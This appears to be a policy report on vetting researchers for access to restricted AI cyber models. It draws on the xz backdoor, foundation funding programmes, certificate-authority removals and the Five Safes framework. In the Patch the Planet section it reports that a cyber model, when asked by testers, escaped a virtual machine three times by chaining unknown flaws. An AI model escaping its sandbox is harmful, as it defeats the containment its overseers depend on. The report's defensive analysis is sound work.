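Tan gained that control gradually. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, which meant nobody else had to approve the changes (The Intercept, 2024). Collin published his last release in January 2023, and Tan published the next one in March. Tan also arranged to receive the reports from Google's automated bug-finding service, and in January 2024 moved the project's website to a host Tan controlled. Cox's timeline contains no sign that anybody checked Tan's identity at any of these steps.

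### The backdoor and the half-second delay

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. On 23 February 2024, Tan added the code for one to xz, disguised as test files. Test files for compression software often look like meaningless data, so other developers had little reason to study them.

Tan released version 5.6.0 the next day. The downloadable package contained an altered build script that was not in the project's public code repository. When a Linux distributor built xz from the package, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the finished program. On several versions of Linux, including Debian and Fedora, the software that handles remote logins also loads part of xz. The backdoor could therefore let the attacker run any command on such a machine without logging in.

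The backdoor caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. Tan released version 5.6.1 on 9 March with a supposed fix, and pressed Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new versions. Another account, which had contributed groundwork for the backdoor in 2023, returned to ask Debian to do the same.

Andres Freund, a software engineer who described himself as "*not* a security researcher", noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. He traced the half-second delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release of xz 5.6.0. By then, the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

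Freund could not begin coordinated disclosure in the usual way, because a maintainer appeared to be the attacker. He instead reported the backdoor to Debian's security team and then to a private mailing list for Linux distributors. Anyone who discovers that a sponsored researcher is misusing an AI model will likewise need a way to report it without going through the sponsor, in case the sponsor is involved.

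### What two years of good work proved

Tan's contributions showed that whoever controlled the account was skilled and patient, but not who that was, whether it was one person, or what they intended. Two weeks after the disclosure, people on a security mailing list were still trying to determine who Tan might work for, and Jacob Bachmeyer called finding enough evidence to settle the question "a big 'if'".

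Cryptographic signatures didn't help. Developers sign their releases with a secret key so that users can detect forgeries, but a valid signature confirms only that the release came from someone with the key. Anthony Liguori pointed out on the day of the disclosure that the attacker clearly had the signing key, and advised against trusting even older packages from the project's site.

A long record of valid bug reports has the same weakness as Tan's record of patches. A well-funded attacker could build one for relatively little money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker's 2024 offer of $5 million to $7 million for previously unknown ways of breaking into iPhones, far more than two years of a good engineer's salary. An intelligence service could pay several people to behave impeccably and would need only one of them to get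 access.

### The checks that might have stopped Tan

A sponsor could have asked for a passport and a live selfie, as HackerOne and Anthropic may do. This would probably have discouraged an ordinary criminal, but if Tan worked for a government, that government could have supplied a genuine passport in a false name.

Tan would have had more trouble if a sponsor had asked for references from two people who had worked with Tan elsewhere or met Tan in person. The sponsor could also have looked up Kumar and Ens before giving weight to their complaints, and found that neither seemed to exist outside the mailing list. That might not have exposed Tan, but it would have relieved some of the pressure on Collin. Sponsors of AI users should expect the same tactic, since a volunteer with a long queue may be tempted to approve an application because strangers keep complaining about the delay.

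The check most likely to work would have been for a second person to build the package from the public repository and compare it with the one Tan was offering. The comparison would have revealed the altered script. Cox notes that legitimate packages also contain extra build scripts, so the reviewer would have had to compare each one with its standard version, which a computer can do. This check does not depend on knowing who Tan was. Arch Linux, another distributor, began building xz from the repository on 28 March, the day before Freund's announcement.

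Xz had no foundation to demand or pay for any of this. A foundation might also have gotten Collin trustworthy help in 2022, before he needed to rely on Tan.

A little evidence suggests that having an institution behind a project helps protect it. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, announced that it had refused a series of suspicious emailed requests to make newcomers the maintainers of a popular project. But the newcomers had done little work on the project, so they were much easier to turn down than Tan.

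Tan had to publish the backdoor to use it, which gave Freund and everyone else a chance to notice it. AI access is harder to police in this respect, because a researcher who gets an exploit from a restricted model can keep it secret from everyone except the AI company and perhaps a sponsor.

### How Apache and Debian admit people

Established projects have formal procedures for deciding whom to trust with their code. Apache and Debian (a version of Linux made by volunteers) both look first for a record of useful work, but then check different things.

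| | Xz in 2022 | Apache | Debian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Tan's patches, and pressure from apparent strangers | Existing members of the project propose a contributor | An existing developer acts as the applicant's advocate |
| Identity | No known check | A signed agreement with the contributor's name | Existing developers sign the applicant's cryptographic key |
| Decision | One maintainer | Usually at least three votes in favour and no veto | Account managers, after an assessment of skills and knowledge |
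| New releases | One maintainer could publish alone | At least three votes in favour | One developer can usually upload a new version of a package |

Apache's agreement is mainly about copyright and patents. Contributors confirm that they have the right to give Apache their code, but Apache doesn't normally check their names against identity documents. Tan could probably have signed the agreement and won the vote.

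Apache's rules would have hindered Tan more when it came to releases. Before members vote for a release, they must download the package, check its signature, and build and test it on their own machines. Three people doing this might still have missed the xz backdoor, which activated only under particular conditions. But Tan could not have published a version alone, and any of the three might have asked about the odd script.

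Debian takes more care over identity. Developers traditionally meet an applicant in person and look at a government document before signing the applicant's key. Since 2020, Debian has also accepted endorsements from developers who have worked with the key's owner online, which helps people who live far from other developers. An endorsement of this kind shows that the same person has been using the key all along, so Tan could have earned one.

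Once admitted, a Debian developer can usually update a package without a second person's approval, so Apache's votes on releases would complement Debian's identity checks. A sponsor for AI access could combine the two by meeting the researcher once and then requiring a colleague to approve the most dangerous requests, such as those for a working exploit for widely used software. Few volunteer projects have a colleague available at all hours, so approvals would sometimes be slow.

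### The removal of Russian maintainers

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had banned the University of Minnesota after its deceptive patches, removed about a dozen people with Russian connections from the Linux kernel's list of maintainers, which records who is responsible for each part of the code. He cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that they could return if they provided sufficient documentation.

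Other developers asked which requirements he meant. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that the change would stand and that, as a Finn, he would not support Russian aggression. A few days later another senior developer, James Bottomley, explained more fully that people could not be on the list if their employer was under American sanctions, or if a sanctioned company owned or controlled it. He apologised for how the project had handled the removals.

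The maintainers lost their roles because of a rule about their employers, despite years of good contributions. Nobody had accused them of submitting bad code, and their earlier work stayed in the kernel. The kernel's developers live all over the world, but the Linux Foundation and much of the project's support are American. A sponsorship scheme under the same foundation would have to exclude these maintainers too.

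Some organisations have taken steps to reduce this risk. The body that manages RISC-V, an open design for computer chips, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about American trade restrictions. A foundation in Switzerland could keep vouching for a researcher whom American law excluded, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not act on its recommendation.

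The first explanation that people affected by the removals saw was a vague legal reason in a change to a text file. A sponsor that has to withdraw access because of sanctions should at least tell the researcher which rule applies and what evidence would reverse the decision.

### Anthropic's grants and credits

AI companies have given open-source foundations money but little say over who may use their models. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it said it had donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The money was meant to help maintainers cope with the flaws that AI was finding.

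Foundations choose how to spend their donations, but maintainers who want to use Claude apply directly to Anthropic through Claude for Open Source. Anthropic selects the maintainers, who then run the model themselves. The Glasswing announcement mentions no role for foundations in recommending applicants. In June, Anthropic said that maintainers of critical open-source software would have priority in a later expansion of Glasswing.

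The Linux Foundation received access to Mythos Preview for its own security work as one of Glasswing's launch partners. But the top tier's limits on numbers and team membership would prevent the foundation from sponsoring thousands of volunteers.

In August Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers. Their work can include fixing flaws in popular projects or automating repairs in ways other projects can copy. Anthropic planned to start with a few large grants. It chooses the organisations, which then use Claude and decide which maintainers to help.

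Giving credits to a foundation is closer to delegation than the earlier grants were. The foundation could decide to help a neglected library like xz before a famous project. But choosing whom to help is different from vouching for someone who wants to use the model directly. Credits cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash, and organisations can spend them only on Anthropic's products.

### Patch the Planet

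OpenAI's main programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, puts a security firm between the models and the maintainers. Since June 2026, engineers from Trail of Bits have run the models and written fixes, with help from HackerOne and the research firm Calif.

Maintainers apply through Trail of Bits. An engineer works with each accepted project for a week, starting with a conversation about what the maintainers need. According to OpenAI, maintainers control which patches they accept and how they disclose flaws. They also receive six months of ChatGPT Pro and may get access to Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws, but only the engineers get access to the most capable cyber models.

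In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl and Python. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 public sets of proposed changes, 37 of which maintainers had already accepted. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving the reports.

By early November the programme had grown to 72 codebases. The running totals in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* show how far the work has got:

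| Stage | Issues | Share of all issues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Still waiting for a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the existing patches, which is a good sign of their quality. The favourable comments on the same page are weaker evidence, because Trail of Bits chose which maintainers to quote. Most of the flaws had no patch, even though the programme was built around writing patches.

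Pesoli and colleagues explain this by adding up the effort of generating a suspected flaw, confirming it, preparing a fix, and getting the maintainers to review and release it. With AI, generating a suspected flaw takes very little effort, but the maintainers' time has not grown to match. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Asking the same people to vet and supervise AI users would take time away from fixing flaws.

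Having professionals operate the model also avoids a technical danger. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers use to isolate risky software. It escaped three times, and in the last attempt it found and combined three previously unknown flaws. A security firm can prepare for this with spare hardware and a separate network, which a volunteer running the same model at home would probably lack.

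The programme's hardest test so far involved PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In August, Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model, to find a critical flaw in PHP. OpenAI says that the security company Wiz independently discovered that flaw and a second one. PHP's maintainers led work on fixes for two months while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections.

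The group tried to keep both flaws secret until the patches came out on 21 October. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process broke down at the last moment and many sites went offline as a precaution. OpenAI then published a five-stage plan for handling such discoveries. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that, under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

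All the known participants in the PHP case were established organisations or PHP's own maintainers, and the secret still got out early. Vetting the person who uses the model solves only part of the problem, because everyone who helps with the fix also has to keep the flaws secret. Wiz's discovery shows that restricting one company's access would not have kept the flaws hidden.

### Akrites and the influence of members

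In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a shared incident response team, to deal with the large number of AI-discovered flaws. The team receives reports of flaws in open-source software, helps maintainers fix them and coordinates disclosure. Its founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Citi and JPMorganChase.

Akrites members pay fees in one of three tiers and each lend it one to ten engineers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. In its first two months, Akrites received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. The lent engineers give it much more capacity than a typical foundation has. They could assess a researcher's work competently, although their employers would be paying them to repair software, not to investigate people.

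Akrites will also act as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages that nobody is looking after. This would not have covered xz in 2022, because its maintainer was answering emails and, by the end of that year, the project appeared to have a second maintainer.

The members' money would create a conflict of interest if a foundation started vouching for AI users. If OpenSSF recommended a researcher and Anthropic denied access, OpenSSF would have to challenge a company that funds it and belongs to Akrites. OpenAI and Anthropic also work together inside the Linux Foundation on standards for AI agents, so a dispute over one researcher could affect other projects. Banks and software companies might also prefer researchers who work on the components they use, or worry about one who often embarrasses them by finding flaws in their products.

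Having many members limits the power of any one of them. If Anthropic withdrew its support, the Linux Foundation could still rely on hundreds of other companies. Smaller foundations are more exposed. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation turned down a $1.5 million US government grant for security work because the conditions would have restricted its diversity programmes. A few months later Anthropic promised it the same amount over two years. The foundation had shown that it would refuse money on principle, but it now had more reason to stay on good terms with an AI company.

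The US government is another possible influence. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse that is expected to involve CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department. Akrites plans to coordinate with government efforts, and Anthropic says it supports both. A researcher outside the United States might reasonably ask whether a report to Akrites could reach the Defense Department before a fix was ready.

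A foundation could protect itself by having its projects elect the people who vet researchers, paying these vetters from a fund that no single member controls, and publishing how often the AI companies reject its recommendations. Apache already separates money from authority to some extent, because contributors take part as individuals and companies cannot buy votes on a project.

### What a foundation could vouch for

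A foundation can most easily confirm that someone maintains a particular project. It could tell an AI company how long that person has been able to publish releases and whether a second person must approve them. The company could then relax its safeguards only for that project's code.

The added risk would be smaller than it first appears, since a maintainer can already harm the project's users by publishing malicious code. Some added risk would remain, because a secret exploit is harder to trace to its author than a malicious release and works against everyone who has not installed the fix.

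Foundations can offer much less to independent researchers who find flaws but don't maintain a project. A project may know these researchers only from a few good reports, and Collin knew Tan far better than that. In 2023 Tan would have qualified for a maintainer's attestation, and xz would have been a sensible choice for a programme like Patch the Planet. Tan would then have received early reports of xz's other flaws, but an experienced engineer would also have spent a week reading the code.

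## Certificate authorities: delegated trust on the web

Web browsers have relied on outside institutions to vouch for websites since the 1990s. A certificate authority is an organisation, usually a company, that uses a digital signature to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browser makers can't check every site themselves, so they decide which authorities to trust, monitor them, and occasionally remove one. An AI company that recognised sponsors for security researchers would have to choose and oversee them in much the same way.

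### How a browser decides that a site is genuine

Every browser uses a root store, which lists the authorities' master certificates, or roots, that the browser trusts. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft maintain the main root stores. An authority normally keeps its root's secret key offline and uses it to sign intermediate certificates. It then uses the intermediates' keys to sign the certificates for individual websites.

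When somebody opens a bank's website, the browser checks this chain:

1. The bank's server sends its site certificate, which contains the bank's web address and public key, together with the intermediate certificate.
2. The browser checks that the address matches the one the user asked for and that the certificate hasn't expired.
3. It uses the intermediate's public key to check the signature on the site certificate.
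4. It finds the root in its root store and uses the root's public key to check the signature on the intermediate certificate.
5. It has the server sign data from the new connection, which the server can do only if it holds the secret key that matches the site certificate.

To get an ordinary certificate, a bank only has to prove that it controls its web address. The certificate authority does not check whether the bank is honest, so a fraudster who registers a similar address can get a valid certificate for it.

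None of these steps limits an authority to particular websites. For years, a small company in the root store could sign a certificate for google.com and almost every browser would accept it, even if Google had never dealt with that company. Attackers could therefore choose the weakest authority, just as they could choose the most careless sponsor of AI access. Websites also had little reason to pay more for a careful authority, because a careless one could still endanger them.

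### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. In 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar to help spy on people in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the investigation by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, which copied the disks of 265 systems.

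The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. DigiNotar had stored its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs.

*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, lists false certificates for Facebook, Skype, the CIA and MI6, among others. DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a physically well-protected room, but one username and a weak password gave access to all of them over the network. The public web servers ran outdated software. DigiNotar had been paying another security firm for regular penetration tests and audits.

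DigiNotar's staff discovered the break-in on 19 July, after they repaired an automated test that compared certificates with the company's records. They revoked the false certificates they could find, and by the end of the month they thought they had contained the problem. The company did not warn the public or the browser makers.

DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for google.com, which did not appear in its records. Browsers could check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, but the server returned "good" for any certificate DigiNotar had not revoked, including false ones the company didn't know existed.

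From 4 August, an attacker used the google.com certificate to intercept traffic to Google on a large scale. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since several people can share an address and one person can use more than one.

The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome had rejected DigiNotar's certificate because of an extra check it ran for Google's own sites. Most other websites had no such protection.

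DigiNotar had therefore known about the break-in for 40 days before the public did, and the mass interception began 16 days into that period. If it had told the browser makers in July, they could have blocked its certificates before most of the victims connected.

DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, had claimed the breach would have little material effect on the business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations. Most of the browser makers that still trusted the company then removed it, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. The government needed time to replace its DigiNotar certificates, and the tax administration kept using some of them after November with extra security measures.

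### Certificate Transparency

After DigiNotar, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that show which authority issued each site's certificates. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a nearly finished version to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry, usually within a day. The authority includes these timestamps in the final certificate.

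Since 2018, Chrome has required all newly issued public certificates to have timestamps from public logs. An intruder therefore has to log a false certificate for Chrome to accept it, which gives the site's owner a chance to notice.

The logs use a Merkle tree to prevent anyone from secretly deleting an entry. The log computes a hash of each certificate, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash represents the entire log. Deleting or changing an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had saved the earlier hash could detect the change. Proving that a log of a million certificates contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

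But the logs only help if somebody checks them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the certificate authority Fina CA issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that helps devices find websites. It found no evidence of abuse, but admitted that it should have used the logs to catch the certificates earlier, according to *The number of mis-issued 1.1.1.1 certificates grow*. A small charity probably won't notice an unauthorized certificate for its website if a large internet security company can miss them for one of its best-known services.

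### Symantec

The logs helped expose problems at Symantec, one of the world's largest authorities. Its brands included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, and it accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015. That year Google discovered that Symantec had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found more Symantec certificates that the domains' owners had apparently never requested.

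Symantec had allowed several outside organisations to issue certificates and had not supervised them properly. According to gHacks' *Google*, Symantec knew about these deficiencies. Its annual audits had not forced it to correct them. A sponsor of AI access could create the same problem by letting a partner approve researchers on its behalf.

Removing Symantec immediately would have put warnings on a large share of the web. In March 2017 Google proposed rejecting Symantec's older certificates in stages. The SANS Internet Storm Center listed the first age limits as 33, 27 and 21 months in successive versions of Chrome. Loeb (2017) reported that the limit would eventually fall to 279 days, and cited a debate over whether the largest authorities were too big to fail. Symantec complained that Google had singled it out, although the certificates in question involved several authorities.

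After months of argument, Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gave Symantec's customers time to move to new infrastructure that another organisation would run. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017). According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 stopped trusting certificates that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 those issued before June 2016. Chrome 70 rejected the rest in October 2018.

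Removing Symantec took 19 months from Google's first proposal, whereas browsers had removed DigiNotar within days. The cases differed in that there was no sign that an intruder was using Symantec to spy on people. Even so, because Symantec was so large, browser makers had to keep trusting certificates they had doubts about.

### Entrust

Google removed Entrust in 2024, although Entrust had suffered no single disaster comparable to DigiNotar's. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, described persistent problems going back to 2020.

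In one case, more than 26,000 Entrust certificates lacked information that the industry's rules required. The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke them, but it took much longer because many customers could not replace theirs quickly. The missing information didn't endanger anyone, so Entrust could reasonably argue that breaking working websites would do more harm than revoking the certificates late. The browser makers argued, more convincingly, that an authority that couldn't revoke certificates on time over a formality might also fail to do so in an emergency.

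Google continued to trust certificates Entrust had issued by 11 November 2024 and rejected later ones, so existing websites kept working until they had to renew. Chrome applied the cutoff using timestamps from the public logs, because an authority could have backdated a new certificate. WoSign, a Chinese authority, had been caught doing this in 2016.

In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) wrote for Entrust that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision. Cloudflare explained that Entrust kept serving customers by working with another authority, SSL.com. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

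### Permissions, automation and shorter lifetimes

Website owners can now restrict which authorities may issue certificates for them by publishing a CAA record in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Since 2017, every authority has had to check this record before issuing a certificate. If a bank's record names only DigiCert, any other authority that receives a fraudulent application must refuse it. The check protects against applicants who deceive an authority, but it would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who could have skipped it.

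Automation has made certificates much easier to replace. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that began issuing certificates in 2015, gives a website's software a random code to publish at an agreed location. The authority then checks for the code from its own computers and issues a certificate if it finds it. The software can repeat this automatically before each certificate expires. A site can also switch quickly to another authority if browsers remove its current one from their trusted lists.

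Shorter lifetimes limit how long a stolen or mistakenly issued certificate can be used, which matters because some software never checks whether an authority has revoked a certificate. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days in stages. The lifetimes below come from the timetable in Machine Herald (2026).

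| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | New site certificates last at most 200 days |
| March 2027 | The maximum falls to 100 days, and Chrome stops trusting authorities' keys of a type called ECDSA P-256 |
| September 2027 | Chrome accepts at most two active roots from each authority |
| March 2029 | The maximum falls to 47 days, and authorities may reuse a check of domain control for only 10 days |

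Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced the change to keys as part of a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Chrome also plans to support Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format that makes public logging part of issuing a certificate. DigiCert describes the limit of two roots.

Browser makers also restrict the authorities' own root certificates. According to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*, Chrome requires separate roots for websites and was due to remove three DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026. According to *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. Even an authority with a perfect record must therefore replace its roots periodically.

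### The removals of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Chrome's security team lost confidence in two certificate authorities, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* explained that an authority's value to users must exceed the risk of trusting it. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* noted that Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from the affected roots after 31 July.

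A more urgent case came in October 2026. eMudhra, one of the few Indian authorities that major browsers trusted, had created eight intermediate certificates with secret keys that anyone could guess. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that one key should have been a random 384-bit number but was 4, and that two others were 56 and 115. A 384-bit number has about 4 × 10^115 possible values, far too many to guess.

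eMudhra had created the keys in April 2025, and two independent audits failed to catch the mistake. The company blamed a flaw in one step of its procedure, so an auditor who checked only that staff had followed the procedure would have missed it. A short program that tried small numbers would have found the problem immediately.

*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) describes how a researcher called Wayne demonstrated the flaw by signing a message with all eight keys. Anyone holding one of those keys could have impersonated any website. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA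 Certificates* (2026) notes that Chrome users didn't have to restart their browsers.

Other software was harder to protect because many devices and programs have their own root stores, and some ignore revocations. The original intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040, so an old device might continue to trust them for years.

Google blocked the dangerous certificates at once but initially kept trusting eMudhra's other root while it asked how the company handled its keys. The answers did not satisfy Google. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* set a cutoff of 16 November for new certificates and did not affect older ones.

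eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). That is tiny compared with Symantec's business, but Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public file on the incident, links to reports that two Indian government websites would not load. India's technology ministry accused some social media accounts of fearmongering, while CERT-In, the country's national CSIRT, warned that attackers could use the keys to impersonate websites. eMudhra found no evidence of a breach and decided to leave the business, which had brought in only 1% of its revenue.

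### The dispute over Article 45

American organisations run all four main root stores, so they can exclude an authority that another country's government trusts. The European Union tried to limit this power when it revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identity and signatures. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which confirm the legal identity of the organisation behind a site. Only providers approved and supervised by a member state may issue them.

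Hundreds of scientists, several digital rights groups and Mozilla objected to the draft in late 2023. They feared that browsers would have to trust any authority on a government's list and could not remove it or impose stricter security rules. A government could then pressure an authority into issuing a false certificate and use it to read its citizens' traffic. Kazakhstan had attempted interception more openly in 2019 by telling people to install a government root certificate, which Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked.

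The European Commission and other supporters answered that the providers were audited companies under public supervision, and that the certificates would help people see who ran a website. They also objected to a few foreign companies deciding which European authorities could operate on the web without having to give reasons and hear appeals, as a public regulator must. The argument about showing who ran a website is weaker than it sounds, because browsers had already stopped prominently displaying organisations' names after research found that few users noticed them. The objection to the companies' power is stronger, because although root programmes publish their policies and debate many cases in public, an authority that loses the debate has no independent body to appeal to.

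The final law, adopted in 2024, was a compromise. According to a recital, browser makers remain free to secure and encrypt web traffic with the technology they consider most appropriate. They may also take precautionary measures against a certificate if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. They must notify the Commission and the national supervisor, which investigates. If the supervisor does not withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

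Critics still worry about that last step, and the DigiNotar case gives them some support. The Dutch regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of qualified signatures on 14 September 2011, 11 days after the government and most browser makers stopped trusting it. Mozilla had first exempted DigiNotar's government certificates at the Dutch government's request, then had to reverse that decision. A supervisor may also hesitate to shut down an authority that its own government's websites depend on.

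The EU's planned guidance on access to AI models could lead to a similar argument if it became binding and required companies to accept intermediaries that member states had approved. A reasonable arrangement would let an AI company suspend an intermediary immediately, but require the company to give reasons and submit to an independent review. The reviewer should not be the government that approved the intermediary.

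### Applying these methods to sponsors

Certificate authorities have a much easier job than sponsors would. A computer can check whether someone controls a website, but nobody can check today whether a researcher will misuse an exploit next month. The web's methods therefore suit some parts of vetting better than others:

| What a sponsor might attest | How to check it | How often |
|---|---|---|
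| The researcher controls a university account | Automatically, through the university's sign-in system | Every session |
| The researcher still works there | Automatically, from staff records | Every few days |
| The researcher has found genuine flaws | From reports that software makers have confirmed | Yearly |
| The researcher will behave responsibly | By judgement before approval and supervision afterwards | Continuously |

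Short terms would work well for the first two. If an employee left, access would end within days even if the administrator forgot to close the account. Repeating the whole review every 47 days would be very expensive. Each researcher would need almost eight reviews a year, so vetting 10,000 researchers would take about 350 full-time staff, compared with 45 to vet them once. Sponsors would probably start approving renewals without reading them.

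A public log of approvals could make sponsors more accountable, but criminals and intelligence services could use a list of names to choose whose accounts to attack. Certificate Transparency has a milder version of this problem, since companies have revealed unannounced products by obtaining certificates for them. The log could instead publish the sponsor's name, the date, and a hash of the researcher's identity combined with a secret random number. The secret number would prevent someone from hashing the names of well-known researchers and looking for matches.

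Outsiders could then see that a sponsor had suddenly approved 500 people, but not whether those people were honest. Researchers also couldn't search the log for someone impersonating them, as website owners can with certificate logs, so the AI company would have to contact each named person through an address it had found independently.

Limiting whom each sponsor can vouch for would address the problem of attackers choosing the weakest sponsor. In 2013, Google restricted the certificate authority run by France's cyber agency, ANSSI, to French domains after a certificate under the authority's control had allowed the French Treasury to inspect traffic to Google's sites. An AI company could similarly let a university vouch only for its own staff and students, and a foundation only for the maintainers of its projects. An outside attacker would first have to join one of these communities. Bug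 bounty platforms have no such natural boundary, so they would have to be limited to vouching for work on the targets in their bounty programmes.

If a sponsor kept poor records but had approved no known attackers, the AI company could treat it as browser makers treated Entrust, accepting no new researchers from it and letting existing approvals expire. If intruders had taken over the sponsor's systems, the company should suspend everyone the sponsor had approved until someone else had rechecked them. It could do this faster than a browser maker can, because the model runs on its own servers or those of its cloud providers, so the suspension would not depend on users updating old devices. But the company could not take back an exploit that the model had already written.

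A sponsor that vouched for a third of all researchers would be as hard to remove as Symantec was. The AI company could limit each sponsor's share and arrange in advance for other sponsors to take over its researchers. It should also require sponsors to report a break-in within a day, and punish hiding a break-in more severely than suffering one. A small bounty platform or foundation that expected to lose its recognition after any breach would have the same strong commercial reason to keep quiet that DigiNotar had.

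## Accredited researchers and the Five Safes

Statistical offices, unlike certificate authorities, have to decide which people to trust with confidential records about millions of others, then make sure those people handle the records properly for years. Britain does this through a national system that accredits the researcher, the project and the place where the work happens.

### Why statistical offices let outsiders in

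Tax records can show whether a training scheme raised people's earnings, and hospital records can show whether a drug causes harm years later. But the same records could reveal a neighbour's income or illness. Even without names, a person's age, occupation and postcode may be enough to identify them. Removing those details too would protect people better but leave researchers with much less to study.

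Desai, Ritchie and Welpton's *Five Safes* explains that public bodies traditionally either anonymised their data before distributing it, which assumes that users can't be trusted, or trusted users to keep to signed confidentiality agreements. Some kept the data and made researchers visit a secure room to use it. Many now let researchers connect from their own desks to a secure environment where they can analyse the records but not take them away.

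AI companies' access tiers are a similar mixture, since refusals limit everybody, as anonymisation does, unless the company has vetted them.

### The five questions

The Five Safes are five questions about any plan to give people access to sensitive data. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) devised the framework in 2003 to explain a new secure laboratory to its board. It had four questions at first, and the one about data came a few years later. The table shows three ways an office might release the same dataset, with examples adapted from *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023).

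| Question | Open data | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects: is this use appropriate? | No control | Online application | Application that a person reviews |
| People: will the users behave properly? | No control | Licence terms | Compulsory training |
| Settings: does the place of access limit misuse? | No control | Online guidance | Isolated environment |
| Data: how much could the records reveal? | Fully anonymised | Little geographical detail | Only names and other direct identifiers removed |
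| Outputs: could the results identify someone? | No control | No control | Staff check every result |

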